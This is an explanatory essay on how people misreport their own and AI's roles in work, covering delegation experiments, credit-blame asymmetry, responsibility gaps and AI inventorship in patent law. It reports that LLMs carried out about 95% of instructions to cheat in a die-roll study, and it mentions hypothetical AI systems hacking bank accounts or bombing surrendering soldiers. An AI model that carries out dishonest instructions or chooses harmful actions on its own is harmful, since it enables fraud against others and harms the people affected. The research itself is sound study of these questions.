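One sign that the shifting is deliberate is a gap between what people privately think and what they publicly say. Zindulka and colleagues cite earlier work by Draxler and colleagues on the "AI ghostwriter effect", in which people felt little ownership of AI-written text but still didn't name the AI as its author. They knew the AI had written it and might have been hiding its role, but they might also have thought that authors should credit people and not tools.

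People who accept a cost to involve an AI are harder to explain away. Tontrup and Sprigman (2025), in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, used a dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide some money and the other has no say. It worked as follows:

1. A player called the Allocator received $10 to divide with a Recipient.
2. The Allocator could involve ChatGPT in the decision, which made the experiment take much longer.
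3. If the Allocator did so, ChatGPT carried out the transfer by telling the Recipient a code that they needed for the payment.
4. In a control condition, a simple computer program took ChatGPT's place and everything else about the decision stayed the same.

About 35% of Allocators chose to involve ChatGPT despite the delay, and they gave the Recipient significantly less money. In the control condition, a simple program also stood between the two players. If Allocators only wanted distance from the Recipient, the program should have served them just as well. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that people saw ChatGPT as able to take on some of the responsibility, which made it easier to keep more of the money. Allocators who held the AI more responsible for the transfer were also more likely to involve it.

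The Allocators decided for themselves whether to use ChatGPT, so perhaps those who already planned to keep more money were the ones who chose it, and it didn't change what they gave. The evidence against this is that "prosocial" Allocators, who normally share more, were more likely to involve ChatGPT. If it had no effect, the group that used it should have been more generous. Tontrup and Sprigman think prosocial Allocators used it more because generous people feel worse about keeping the money and so have more guilt to avoid.

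But the people who chose ChatGPT could have differed in other ways. They may have been more curious about it or less bothered by the delay, and a plain computer program wouldn't attract curious people in the same way. Researchers would need to assign ChatGPT to some Allocators at random to find out how it affects the transfer. This result is decent evidence that some people want an AI involved when they do something selfish, and weaker evidence that the AI makes them more selfish.

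### What people gain by delegating to other people

Economists found similar behaviour with human delegates before ChatGPT. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), participants either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, often close to nothing. According to *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, the participants tended to hire the agents who would give away the least. Participants therefore didn't have to make the selfish choice themselves, and the agents who made it were doing the job they were hired for.

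Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested more directly whether people delegate to escape blame. They put participants in groups of four with 20 points to divide. The fair division gave everyone 5 points, and the unfair one gave players A and B 9 points each and the other two players 1 point each. Player A could choose a division or leave the choice to player B. In some groups, one of the other two players could then give up one point to deduct up to seven points from the others.

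Player A delegated three times as often when punishment was possible. When B then made the unfair choice, B received most of the punishment and A received almost none. When participants played ten rounds, delegation became more common, and the punishers never realized what A was doing.

This is stronger evidence of strategy than Tontrup and Sprigman's, because Bartling and Fischbacher changed the risk of punishment, which a strategic person would care about. In another version, player A could delegate to a computerised die that chose the unfair division 40% of the time. A still escaped some of the blame, though less than by delegating to a person, so even a delegate without a mind can be useful as an excuse.

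Delegating to an AI might deflect blame even better than delegating to a person. Hüholt and Szech cite an experiment by Feier and colleagues (2021) in which people punished someone less for a bad outcome if that person had delegated to a machine instead of a human. But an experiment like Bartling and Fischbacher's, with an AI as the delegate and punishment possible in only some groups, would show much more clearly whether operators involve AI to avoid other people's blame or mainly to feel better about themselves.

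Delegating to a machine can also make people less selfish, as the study of the collective risk dilemma found. In that game, a group loses out if its members contribute too little in total, so someone who programs an agent to contribute nothing may lose money too. By contrast, Tontrup and Sprigman's Allocators could only gain by giving less.

### Leaving the dishonest part to the machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied how people cheat when a machine does it for them. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one US cent for each point reported, so reporting a 2 as a 6 earned four extra cents. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reports to a simple machine agent in one of three ways. A second experiment, in which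 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results.

| How the participant reported the rolls | Approximate share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine which number to report for each roll | 75% |
| Chose the data used to train the machine | 50% |
| Set the machine's goal on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | 15% |

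Someone who writes the machine's rules has to spell out the lie, for example by telling it to report a 6 whenever the die shows a 2. If they turn the dial towards profit instead, the machine produces the false number without being told to, so they can say, "I only asked for a good result." The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's interview *Tempted to cheat?* compares this to telling someone to "minimize my tax burden" and looking the other way.

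This denial can succeed, since Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed users much less when the AI had chosen the harmful step itself. A consultant who asks for "the strongest possible case for this market" would similarly be blamed less than one who asks for an invented figure.

The first experiment assigned people at random, so it doesn't have the self-selection problem of the dictator game. The figure of 15% probably exaggerates the dishonesty, though, because only the setting at the accuracy end of the seven-setting dial counted as honest. Someone who chose the middle may have wanted a sensible balance without thinking of it as lying. But the pattern also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest. Deniability can't be the whole explanation, because people who wrote explicit rules had none and still cheated more than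 those who reported for themselves.

Other results make the participants look less calculating. Köbis and colleagues expected more people to delegate when the instructions could be vague, but about half delegated whichever method they were offered. People used the deniability when they had it but didn't seek it out. In a later experiment, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an LLM. About a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, with no clear difference between the human and the LLM. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, they asked the LLM to declare 82.9% of the income and the human 85.0%, a small difference.

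In the die-roll game, the LLMs carried out about 95% of the instructions to cheat fully, while people carried out about 40%, even though they earned money by complying. A dishonest operator may therefore get little more cover from an AI than from a human assistant, but the AI is much less likely to refuse.

None of this shows that people blame the machine afterwards. Köbis and colleagues recorded what participants asked for, but nobody accused the participants of cheating or made them explain themselves. Participants also answered questions about their moral feelings, but the researchers found no clear pattern in the answers. A person might cheat through a machine and then admit it, or give honest instructions, get a bad result and blame the AI in a panic. Dong and Bocian's participants did treat an AI's approval as an excuse, but they had only imagined making the choices.

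There is good evidence that people forget what an AI contributed, and fairly good evidence that some people use delegation to make selfish or dishonest choices easier. But no experiment has followed the same people from the instructions they give the AI, through a success or failure, to what they tell someone who can reward or punish them. Without one, it is risky to assume that an operator who gives a wrong account is lying.

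### Matching the remedy to the cause

If people give wrong accounts because they forget, they need a record made while they work, or at least someone to ask them soon afterwards. Punishing them would be unfair and wouldn't improve their memories. A record also helps to distinguish forgetting from deliberate misreporting. A consultant who sees the old chat and says, "You're right, that was the AI's idea," had probably forgotten. If the consultant still claims the idea when talking to clients after that, forgetting can't be the whole explanation.

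A record does less for sincere misjudgment. The consultant could reread both lines of the request and still believe that asking the question was the hard part. It would be more useful to ask them to explain the report's ranking of markets, or to redo part of the analysis without the system. A prompt to reflect may help too. Ren's students showed less self-serving attribution when they got one, and since it didn't change what they stood to gain, some of their bias was probably not strategic. (The prompt came before their final answers, though, so it may also have changed how they used the advice.)

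Reminders and training won't do much to stop someone who knows the truth but tells a story that benefits them more. The employer has to change how much they gain from telling it. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance of how a machine will interpret an instruction, and letting people choose not to delegate. Hüholt and Szech suggest testing whether it helps to trace the outcome back to the person who delegated. An employer could also ask for the consultant's account before anyone knows whether the report has succeeded, when the consultant can't yet tell which version will benefit them more.

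A strategic operator can prepare for that too. If the consultant's only recorded instruction is to make the strongest possible case, the record will support the claim that they never asked for a false figure. The employer would have to ask whether the consultant should have expected a false figure and what the consultant did to check for one.

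## Should credit and blame follow the same standard?

Even if the consultant describes the work on both reports honestly and in the same words, the partner still has to decide how much praise the first report deserves and how much blame the second does. Several philosophers think it would be a mistake to assign equal amounts, even when the work was equal.

### Why a user can deserve blame without credit

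Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, argue roughly as follows:

1. People can deserve blame for a bad outcome they didn't intend, if they were reckless or negligent.
2. To deserve credit for a good outcome, people have to put in effort, show talent or make a sacrifice.
3. An LLM lets people produce good text with little of any of these.
4. Using an LLM doesn't excuse anyone from taking care with text that could hurt others.
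5. So someone who does very little can deserve a lot of blame for a harmful output and hardly any credit for a good one.

The first two premises aren't about AI. For example, we blame a driver who hits someone while texting, but we don't praise a driver who texts and arrives safely. Porsdam Mann and colleagues say that generative AI raises the standard for credit, but on their own premises the standard stays the same, and AI lets people produce good work without meeting it. A user who puts in effort can still earn credit.

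Effort is only one way to earn credit. A consultant with twenty years in the industry might show talent in a two-line request for a report. *Authorship Without Writing* (Hurshman, Porsdam Mann et al., 2025) compares LLM users to the "senior author" of an academic paper, who may direct the work without writing it. *What Makes Creation Human?* (Cao, 2026) argues that authorship depends on whether a person's judgment and reasons shape how the work develops. Someone can enter many prompts, regenerate the result repeatedly and pick the final version, yet mostly choose among options the system offered. By Cao's test, the consultant may deserve some credit for the request, if it shaped the report, but little for the rest.

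The argument about blame depends on how much checking we can reasonably expect. Porsdam Mann and colleagues, writing when LLMs often made errors, recommended vetting all output before use. If a system almost never invented figures, a ten-minute skim might be careful enough, and the consultant might not deserve blame for missing a rare invented one.

This asymmetry works against the operator. By this standard, self-serving consultants, who take more credit than blame, should often do the reverse. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, points out that if the argument is right, people who rely more on AI expose themselves to more blame and earn less praise. Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect "achievement gaps", where AI helps produce useful results that no worker can claim as an achievement.

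That gives people like the journalists Ye mentions a reason to keep quiet about using AI. Porsdam Mann and colleagues want authors to state whether, how and why they used an LLM, and to attach the prompts and the resulting text. They did this for their own paper, which began with a brainstorming document from ChatGPT. Many authors will be less willing to disclose their use if it means losing credit.

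Ye wants people to be able to disclose AI use without automatically losing credit. This can fit with the asymmetry if people lose credit only for handing over judgments their job requires them to make. A consultant who used AI to fix the grammar could then say so without losing credit, but one who let it rank the markets would rightly lose some.

### How people in four countries judged the same blog post

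Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested whether ordinary people judge AI users this way. Their 1,802 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore read about Robin, who skims a blog post and publishes it. Robin had written the post by hand, with a standard LLM such as ChatGPT, or with a personalised LLM further trained on Robin's earlier writing. The post was full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

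The table shows how the choice of tool changed the average rating, in points.

| Country | Credit: standard LLM compared with no AI | Credit: personalised LLM compared with standard | Blame: standard LLM compared with no AI | Blame: personalised LLM compared with standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −24.7* | +17.6* | +5.5 | −2.7 |
| United Kingdom | −18.5* | +14.3* | +11.4* | +1.8 |
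| China | −11.8* | +5.1 | −3.1 | +5.3* |
| Singapore | no data | +17.6* | no data | +3.7 |

*Statistically significant. A programming error spoiled the no-AI groups in Singapore.

Using a standard LLM reduced Robin's credit by 12 to 25 points and didn't significantly reduce the blame anywhere, as Porsdam Mann and colleagues would predict. A personalised LLM restored most of the lost credit in the United States and the United Kingdom. It generally didn't change the blame.

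There were exceptions. Chinese participants didn't give Robin significantly more credit for using the personalised LLM, and they blamed Robin slightly more for it. This difference was no longer significant once Earp and colleagues allowed for participants' experience with LLMs and attitudes to technology. British participants blamed Robin more for using either LLM than for writing the post by hand. Earp and colleagues suggest that people may trace a personalised model's errors to faults in the user's own past work. That might explain the Chinese result, but not why British participants blamed Robin more for using the standard model.

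In every group, Robin got more blame for the harmful post than credit for the useful one, even without AI. Earp and colleagues warn that they measured credit and blame on different scales, so this comparison is shaky. The word "disinformation" may also have raised the blame, because it often means a deliberate falsehood.

Robin got the extra credit for past writing, not for doing more work on the new post. This gives operators a reason to say "the system learned from my work" when an output succeeds. That claim, if true, applies to the bad report as much as the good one.

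The results also suggest that "the AI made up the number" is a weak excuse for the consultant. One American participant in Robin's case wrote, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed users much less when an AI had chosen by itself to hack bank accounts, but the user in that story seems to have had no chance to catch the problem. Robin had the post on screen and could have read it properly.

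### When nobody seems to deserve the blame

Some philosophers think machines can cause harm for which no human deserves blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, attributes this to a loss of control over the machine.

The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from the manual how it will behave, so control passes from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias argues that this arrangement stops working when a machine keeps learning after someone has bought it. He imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so the executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The lift had changed its own settings, so the manufacturer couldn't have predicted the delay,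 and nobody in the building had chosen those settings.

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) gives a more violent example: an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Sparrow argues that neither the designers, nor the commander, nor the machine can fairly be held responsible. Kneer and Christen (2023) summarise the reasons in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*: blaming the humans would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home, and nobody can punish a machine that can't suffer.

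Sparrow concludes that because a just war requires someone to answer for the deaths, armies shouldn't use such weapons, rather than that everyone involved should go free. So an operator who says after a harm that nobody could control the system still has to explain why they used it.

The most convincing reply is that people made choices before the machine did anything. The building's owner couldn't have predicted that the lift would strand this executive, but could have expected it to learn something unhelpful eventually and installed an override. Matthias accepts in a footnote that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers, but treats this as a separate issue. It may be the main issue for an investigator who wants to know which decision to change. Killoran and Park note that investigators in aviation and pharmaceuticals can rarely trace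 everything that happened either, but still hold people responsible for how they designed, deployed and governed a product.

Matthias also discusses a machine that diagnoses lung cancer. He says a human expert could check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but people would use the machine precisely where they have no expert. The consultant's case is different because the client was paying for an expert.

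The reply works less well when everyone took reasonable care and the system still did harm. For such cases in war, Champagne and Tonkens's *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* proposes "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the autonomous machines do. Others would make whoever expected to benefit answer for the harm. Under either rule someone has to answer, but that person may have done nothing wrong, so it is less clear that they deserve blame. A firm could also abuse a blank check by getting a junior employee to sign it, which is a good reason to insist on high standing.

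Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, accepts that these gaps exist but denies that they are new or threaten anything worth protecting. She doubts the value of our practices of blame and praise, and cares more about reducing harm and about the people and agendas behind an AI system. But anyone who takes this view still needs to know what those people did.

Most people seem willing to fill this responsibility gap by blaming the AI. Kneer and Christen gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a version of Sparrow's story with either a human pilot or an AI one. Participants were quite willing to hold the AI morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it. The story described the AI as fully capable of making its own decisions, which may be why the result differs from Nyilasy and colleagues' result with loan software.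 Kneer and Christen warn that manufacturers and users could exploit this tendency by shifting blame to the machine.

### What people's anger at an AI can reveal

Killoran and Park agree that AI systems can't be responsible, but they argue against ignoring people who publicly blame an AI, because this blame can help to show what failed. They distinguish three kinds of public blame.

| Kind of blame | What people say | What it suggests went wrong | What to fix |
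|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | "I don't know how it works" | People can't understand how the system reaches its results | Transparency and explanations |
| Diminished control | "I couldn't change what it decided" | The system took over decisions that humans should make | Human oversight |
| Condemnation | "The AI is unethical" | The system crossed a moral or safety line | The norms for its use, as well as the technology |

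If the consultant's client complains, "I can't tell where this number came from," the firm might start linking every figure to its source, which is more useful than explaining that software can't be guilty.

Killoran and Park draw on earlier research, but they present the three kinds in an opinion article and don't test whether each complaint predicts what an investigation later finds. Their idea also works better for the public than for operators, who may have something to gain. A consultant who says "I couldn't change what it decided" might have been using a badly designed tool, or might never have tried to change the result. An investigator should treat the complaint as a lead and check whether the tool let users edit the figures.

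### Different standards, the same facts

People who disagree about what the consultant deserves can still agree on what the consultant did. Ye draws a similar distinction. A record of who contributed what can be evidence, but it can't settle whether a contribution deserves credit or who is responsible for a harm, because those questions depend on the norms of the setting.

This suggests that operators should report the same facts about their own involvement whether the output turns out well or badly, even if the standards for credit and blame differ.

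Under this rule, the partner can still give the consultant little credit for the first report and a lot of blame for the second. But the skim must count as a check for both reports or for neither, so the consultant breaks the rule by telling the partner "I checked the result" and the client "I only passed on what it gave me".

The rule has to cover omissions too, because the consultant could mislead both listeners using only true statements. A fair account would include the same information each time: who set the goal, who chose how to reach it, what the system produced, what the human checked, and what they could have checked but didn't.

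Giving the same facts whether the work succeeds or fails also helps prevent harm. The consultant took the same risk with both reports and got lucky with the first. A partner who hears about the ten-minute skim after the first report can require better checks before a client loses money.

### Harder cases

People should still describe their role differently if they worked more carefully on some outputs than on others. These honest accounts can look self-serving, because careful work succeeds more often. Suppose a consultant properly checks 50 of 100 reports and barely looks at the rest, and errors remain in 2% of the checked reports and 20% of the others. Eleven reports will contain errors. An honest consultant would report doing little on 10 of those 11 failures and a lot on 49 of the 89 successes.

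An investigator therefore can't infer bias from that pattern alone, and needs evidence of the work done on each report. But "I hardly looked at that one" is a poor excuse if carelessness is enough for blame, because it admits carelessness.

Operators may also learn only later what the system did. Suppose the consultant discovers a week afterwards that the system guessed the figure without opening the firm's market database. The consultant should then update the account honestly, by adding to it: "When I sent the report, I thought the figure came from the database. I've since found out that it didn't." This keeps what the consultant knew at the time separate from what came out later. Blame depends mostly on what they knew, or should have known, when they sent the report.

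Such a discovery can fairly reduce the blame. When the user in Carro and Lagnado's story had ordered the hack, participants rated how foreseeable the outcome was for the user at 81 out of 100, compared with 42 when the AI had chosen to hack. The consultant's blame would be reduced less, since invented figures are a well-known risk.

People mostly investigate failures. When a report wins a contract, people rarely ask how the system produced it, although the system may have guessed figures there too. Even honest operators will therefore learn more about the system's part in their failures than in their successes, and their accounts will become more self-serving. A firm could correct for this by investigating some of its successes as well.

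Success can also show that a contribution was better than it seemed. If the consultant chose an unusual question and the client signed because of it, the partner has good reason to think more highly of that choice. The signing changes the partner's opinion but not what the consultant did, and the praise is fair only if the question really was the consultant's.

An operator who gives an AI agent a goal in the morning and collects the result in the evening may not know how the agent got there. In that case, "I don't know how it did that" belongs in an account of a success as much as of a failure, even if it makes the operator sound less impressive.

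## What does patent law reward inventors for saying about AI?

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. In the United States, an applicant has to name the inventors, and only humans qualify. A company whose AI system designs a valuable drug therefore has a strong reason to credit one of its chemists, because it can't get a patent if it names the system as the inventor.

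### Why the named inventor matters

American courts decide who invented something by asking who *conceived* it. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) defines conception as forming in the mind a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". A general goal or research plan isn't enough, so saying "we need a pill that lowers blood pressure" doesn't count as conceiving a drug. A person who works out the molecule and how to make it has usually conceived the drug, even if an assistant does all the laboratory work.

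A patent owner can lose a patent that names the wrong inventors. In April 2026 the federal appeals court that hears patent cases ruled that two cable railing patents owned by Fortress Iron were invalid because they omitted an inventor. IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Upholds District Court’s View That Omission of Coinventor Invalidates Patent* (2026) reports that two Fortress employees and two employees of a partner company conceived the final designs, but the patents left out the partner's employees. The omission came to light only when Fortress sued a competitor for infringement. Fortress managed to add one of the missing inventors but couldn't find the other, Hua-Ping Huang. A court can correct such an error only after everyone concerned has had notice and a chance to be heard, and nobody had been able to notify Huang.

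Fortress Iron's *Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* (2026), filed in May, argues that Huang's employer had owned his rights and passed them to Fortress, so he had nothing left to protect. Fortress warned that the ruling gives every coinventor a "de facto kill switch" over a patent. By then, Fortress had also found Huang and asked the patent office to add his name.

The case did not involve AI, but it could matter a great deal for AI-assisted inventions. Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026) points out that Fortress might have saved its patents in court if it had found Huang in time. If an AI system conceived the whole invention, there would be no human inventor to find, and the owner would seem to have no way to correct the patent.

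### Thaler, who credited his machine

Patent law doesn't reward applicants for giving AI all the credit, as Stephen Thaler did. In 2018 he applied for British patents on two inventions, a drinks container with a fractal wall and a light that flashes in a pattern meant to attract attention, and in 2019 he filed American applications. He named his AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor. He told the US patent office that he hadn't contributed to the conception, signed the inventor's statement on DABUS's behalf, and filed a document assigning all of DABUS's rights to himself.

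So Thaler claimed the patents while saying he wasn't the inventor. The Artificial Inventor Project, the group behind the applications, compares his claim to owning the fruit of one's tree or the calves of one's cows. It says Thaler named DABUS as the inventor to be candid about how the inventions came about, and that taking credit for inventive work one didn't do is unfair to human inventors.

The American appeals court ruled against him in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", and the judges held that this means a human being. They didn't examine whether DABUS had really invented anything, because the patent office hadn't challenged Thaler's account. They also left open whether people can patent what they invent with an AI's help. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023. (By March 2026 it had also declined to hear Thaler's parallel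 copyright case, according to Holland & Knight (2026).)

Thaler lost in Britain too. His own forms stated that he was not an inventor, according to the press summary of the UK Supreme Court's *Thaler (Appellant) v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks (Respondent)* (2023). The court held that an inventor must be a person and that owning a machine doesn't give anyone the right to patent what it produces. But according to JD Supra's *UK Supreme Court Rules Against AI Inventorship of Patents*, the judges didn't rule out a claim from someone who had used AI as a "highly sophisticated tool". NIPC Law's *The Supreme Court's Judgment in DABUS* (2023) cites Lord Kitchin's observation that Thaler had never argued that he was such a person. An applicant with the same machine and output might have done better by describing the machine as a tool.

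Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a more generous view in 2024. According to The Artificial Inventor Project, the court required a human inventor but held that a person can qualify by causing an AI to produce the invention. It sent the application back to the German patent office for further examination. A Swiss court ruled similarly in 2025. These summaries come from Thaler's side, which has an interest in making the wins look broad.

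Thaler then named himself as the inventor in new British applications, arguing that he had caused DABUS to produce the inventions. The patent office refused them, the High Court dismissed his appeal in 2025, and the Court of Appeal declined to hear a further appeal. The European Patent Office's appeal board had earlier seen no reason why an AI's user or owner couldn't name themselves as inventor, but when Thaler did so, the office refused, and the board upheld that refusal in February 2026. Japan's courts also issued a final rejection in 2025. South Africa had granted him a patent in 2021 with DABUS as the inventor, but its patent office doesn't examine the substance of applications before granting them, according to Managing IP's *SCOTUS rejects plea to review DABUS decision*. As of March 2026, rejections in Canada, China, South Korea, New Zealand and Brazil were still under appeal.

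Thaler first said "I am not the inventor" and later said "I am the inventor", but he seems to have maintained throughout that DABUS produced the inventions and that he owned and ran DABUS. He changed only the legal label he put on those facts, unlike the consultant, who gave each listener different facts.

### From "significant contribution" to "laboratory equipment"

Most applicants want to credit a person rather than the machine, so they want to know how much a person has to do to count as the inventor. The patent office has given two answers.

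In February 2024, under its director Kathi Vidal, it required a human to have contributed significantly to every claim in a patent. (The claims are the numbered statements that define what the patent covers.) The USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) borrowed its test from *Pannu v. Iolab*, a 1998 case about people who invent something together. Under the *Pannu* factors, each person must:

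1. contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or, in some cases, to "reducing it to practice", which means making it work;
2. contribute something that isn't insignificant in quality when measured against the whole invention;
3. do more than explain well-known ideas to the real inventors.

Anyone who fails one factor isn't an inventor. The office applied the same test to a person who works alone with an AI, much as if the AI were a colleague. It advised that someone who only gives the system a problem may not qualify, but someone who words a prompt to draw out a particular solution might. Recognising that an output is valuable isn't necessarily enough either, especially if any skilled person would see its value. Owning or overseeing the system doesn't count on its own, but building or training it to solve a specific problem could.

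A new director, John Squires, withdrew all of this in November 2025. The USPTO now describes AI systems as "analogous to laboratory equipment" and other tools, and uses the *Pannu* factors only to decide which people are co-inventors. When one person works with an AI, examiners are to ask "whether that person conceived the invention under the traditional conception standard".

There is a good case for this change. An AI can't legally be a joint inventor, so a test for joint inventors is an odd fit. The third *Pannu* factor makes little sense when there are no other inventors to explain anything to. Courts have also long allowed inventors to use other people's ideas. The USPTO cites a Supreme Court case about Samuel Morse, the telegraph inventor, which held that it didn't matter whether he got his information from books or from talking to scientists. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship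 Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) credits the change with removing confusion, and JD Supra's *IP Hot Topic* notes that it adds no new burden of proof.

Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)* (Garg and Chagoya Cortés, 2026) calls the guidance a significant policy shift. Rich and Borella (2025) think the USPTO is applying the same case law with a different emphasis, because the administration changed and examiners have been told to be more flexible and readier to grant patents. If they are right, an applicant may find it easier to get a patent but no easier to defend it in court, since judges will still apply the older cases.

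The comparison with laboratory equipment also has limits, because a microscope doesn't propose molecules. In 2024 the USPTO accepted that an AI system may do things that would make a human an inventor if a human did them, and even the 2025 notice says that AI can "generate ideas". The 2025 notice also gives applicants less help with such cases. It contains no examples and no advice about bare prompts, while the 2024 guidance came with worked examples, including one about a compound for treating cancer, as WilmerHale's *USPTO Issues Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) describes.

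The 2025 test, read strictly, could be harder to pass than the 2024 test. In 2024, a person who worked alone with an AI only had to contribute significantly to each claim. Now that person must have conceived the complete invention, including every feature in the claim. Whether this is harder depends on whether reading about an invention in a chatbot's answer counts as conceiving it.

### One compound and three ways to describe it

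Suppose a chemist asks an AI model for a compound that blocks a particular enzyme. The model returns one molecule and a recipe for making it. The chemist follows the recipe, tests the compound and finds that it works. The chemist's company wants to patent the molecule.

It isn't clear that the chemist conceived the compound, since the chemist gave the model a goal and the model produced the solution. The USPTO noted in its 2024 guidance that courts don't treat someone as an inventor merely for taking and appreciating another person's invention. But nobody knew that the compound would work until the chemist tested it. In unpredictable fields such as chemistry, courts sometimes hold that conception is complete only once an experiment succeeds, and the USPTO accepted in the same guidance that a successful experiment on an AI's output could sometimes make someone an inventor.

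As support, the office cited a researcher whom a court had recognised as a joint inventor of a cancer treatment. He had found protein sequences with an automated database search and then identified several types of tumour that produced the protein. But he had human co-inventors, so the court didn't have to decide whether any human had conceived the treatment.

The 2025 guidance doesn't settle the chemist's case either. The USPTO says that conception depends on whether the inventor can describe the invention precisely, which the chemist can do after reading the model's answer. If that were enough, anyone who read the answer could claim to be the inventor. But if the idea has to originate with the chemist, the molecule may have no inventor. In April 2026, Crowell & Moring was still unsure what would happen to a patent on an invention conceived entirely by AI.

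The company could describe these same events in three ways.

| What the application states | What the patent office would probably do | Main risk to the company |
|---|---|---|
| The AI model invented the compound. | Reject every claim. | It gets no patent, and competitors could use this filing against a later one that names the chemist. |
| The chemist invented the compound. The application doesn't mention AI. | Presume that the chemist is the inventor, and grant the patent if the compound meets the other requirements. | A court later finds that no human conceived the compound and holds the patent invalid. If the chemist hid this knowingly, a court may also refuse to enforce the patent. |
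| The chemist invented the compound, and the application describes what the model did. | Probably presume the same, though an examiner may ask questions or reject the claims. | The examiner refuses the patent, or a competitor later uses the description to attack it. |

Crediting the model with designing the molecule is arguably the most accurate account, but it is also the only one certain to fail under patent law.

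Leaving AI out of a patent application isn't always misleading. Applicants don't normally list every instrument they used, and a chemist who had redesigned the model's molecule to make it less toxic could reasonably treat the model as another instrument. In this example, though, the omission hides the fact most likely to defeat the patent.

Describing the model's part would protect the company against a charge of deceit, but it can't make up for the lack of a human conception. It would help a chemist who had redesigned the molecule, because it would show what the chemist added. Patent law therefore rewards a full account when the human did a lot and, at least at first, silence when the human did little.

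The law firm Morgan Lewis tells companies to document the human contribution but also to "avoid naming AI systems in application materials". This probably means that applicants shouldn't list an AI as an inventor, but a nervous applicant could take it as advice not to mention AI at all. Fox Rothschild's *AI-Generated Inventions* says a company that would struggle to show human conception can consider keeping the invention as a trade secret. The company could then avoid making any claim about who invented it, but the public wouldn't learn how to make it.

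### Who checks the inventor's word?

Every named inventor normally has to sign an oath or declaration that they believe they are an original inventor of something the patent claims. The Artificial Inventor Project notes that misrepresenting inventorship can bring criminal penalties in the United States and Canada. But inventors swear only to what they believe, so a chemist who is sincerely wrong isn't lying. In Zindulka and colleagues' experiment, people often mistook a chatbot's ideas for their own after about a week. A chemist who signs months after the work could make the same mistake.

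Inventors, their lawyers and others closely involved in an application also owe the patent office a *duty of candour*. They must disclose anything they know that bears on whether the invention deserves a patent. In guidance from 2024, the USPTO gave the example of evidence that an AI had made the contribution a named inventor claimed. Lawyers must also make reasonable inquiries, and the office suggested asking whether and how the inventors used AI. These duties come from separate regulations, so they remained in force when the office withdrew the guidance.

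In practice the duties produce little information. The same 2024 notice told applicants that they would "rarely need to submit information regarding inventorship". Examiners presume that the named inventors are the real ones. They can demand more information if they have a reasonable basis for doubt, but an application that doesn't mention AI gives them little, and they don't normally see the inventor's chats with the AI. The 2024 guidance told examiners to weigh any evidence that a named inventor hadn't contributed enough. The 2025 notice tells them to reject applications that list an AI as an inventor, but has no similar instruction about people who overstate their own part. An examiner is therefore much more likely to stop an applicant who credits the AI than one who conceals what it did.

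Nobody seems to have measured how often patent applicants omit AI's role. The Artificial Inventor Project says that people had claimed AI-generated inventions before DABUS, but that its applications were the first to disclose this proactively. That suggests earlier applicants didn't volunteer the information, but the project is promoting its own candour and gives no count. Counting the applications that mention AI wouldn't show how often applicants omit it, because those who don't mention AI may have used none, used it for something trivial or used it to generate the invention.

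A false account is most likely to come out in a lawsuit. A company accused of infringing a patent can escape liability by showing that the patent is invalid, and it can demand documents and question the inventors under oath. Crowell & Moring advise such companies to ask how the inventors used AI, and advise patent owners to audit their existing patents and record human contributions as they happen. Buyers also have a reason to ask. Atamewan (2026) argues in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build* that they should treat uncertainty about who or what made an invention as a separate risk and account for it in the price.

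People usually investigate failures and leave successes alone, but with patents the pattern is reversed. A competitor has little reason to spend money attacking a worthless patent, so a chemist who took credit for a useless compound will probably never have to defend the claim. If the compound makes a lot of money, someone may go through the chemist's old prompts line by line.

The patent also makes it risky for the company to blame the model later. If the compound harms patients, the company may be tempted to say the model designed it, but any competitor that wanted to make the compound could then quote that statement as evidence that the chemist never invented it.

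## What must a creator say about AI to hold a copyright?

A patent requires a human who conceived the invention, but a copyright requires a human who turned an idea into particular words, lines, colours or sounds, which lawyers call *expression*. Copyright does not protect the idea itself. An artist who imagines a scene and gets an AI system to draw it may therefore have had the idea without creating the expression.

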